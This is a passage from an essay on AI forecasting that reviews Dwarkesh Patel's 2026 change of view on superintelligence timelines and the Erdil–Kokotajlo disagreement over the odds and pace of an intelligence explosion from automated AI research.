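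The defense therefore works for forecasts a year or two ahead, where AI's own trend has been the best precedent. It is much weaker for longer forecasts, because AI's record is too short to show how often such trends continue, speed up or stop.

### What Patel and Erdil still disagree about

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel described a change of mind over about three months. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November 13, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

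Some of Patel's evidence was direct. The evaluation group METR had concluded that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. Patel also relied on a precedent from mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argued that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI does best, because researchers can check whether a new method works and can gain a great deal from trying many combinations of known ideas.

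The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI systems show little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel accepted this but thought it mattered less in AI research, where companies want better results more than new theory. The comparison with mathematics is reasonable on checking but less secure on speed, because an experiment on a large AI model takes far more time and computing power than checking a proof.

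In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) addressed a complaint from a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like recursive self-improvement. Patel agreed that current models cannot automate office work in general, partly because they are poor at learning on the job.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was less persuaded by the same year of progress. In a discussion with Kokotajlo published on November 27 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of the explosion above 50%. In odds, 20% and 50% differ by a factor of four, much less than the factor of 11 between Hanson and Yudkowsky on local takeover.

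The next year will test part of Kokotajlo's view. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. If he puts the probability at 55% and a skeptic puts it at 10%, a year without full automation would halve the odds in favor of his view over the skeptic's, while full automation would multiply them by 5.5.

Erdil's main doubt, however, is about what happens after that. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to keep finding large improvements even with a fixed supply of chips and data, fitting years of progress into months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to be confident that this process would go far before it stalled. Estimates of how quickly research gets harder are split, favoring Kokotajlo for computer chips and Erdil for the whole economy.
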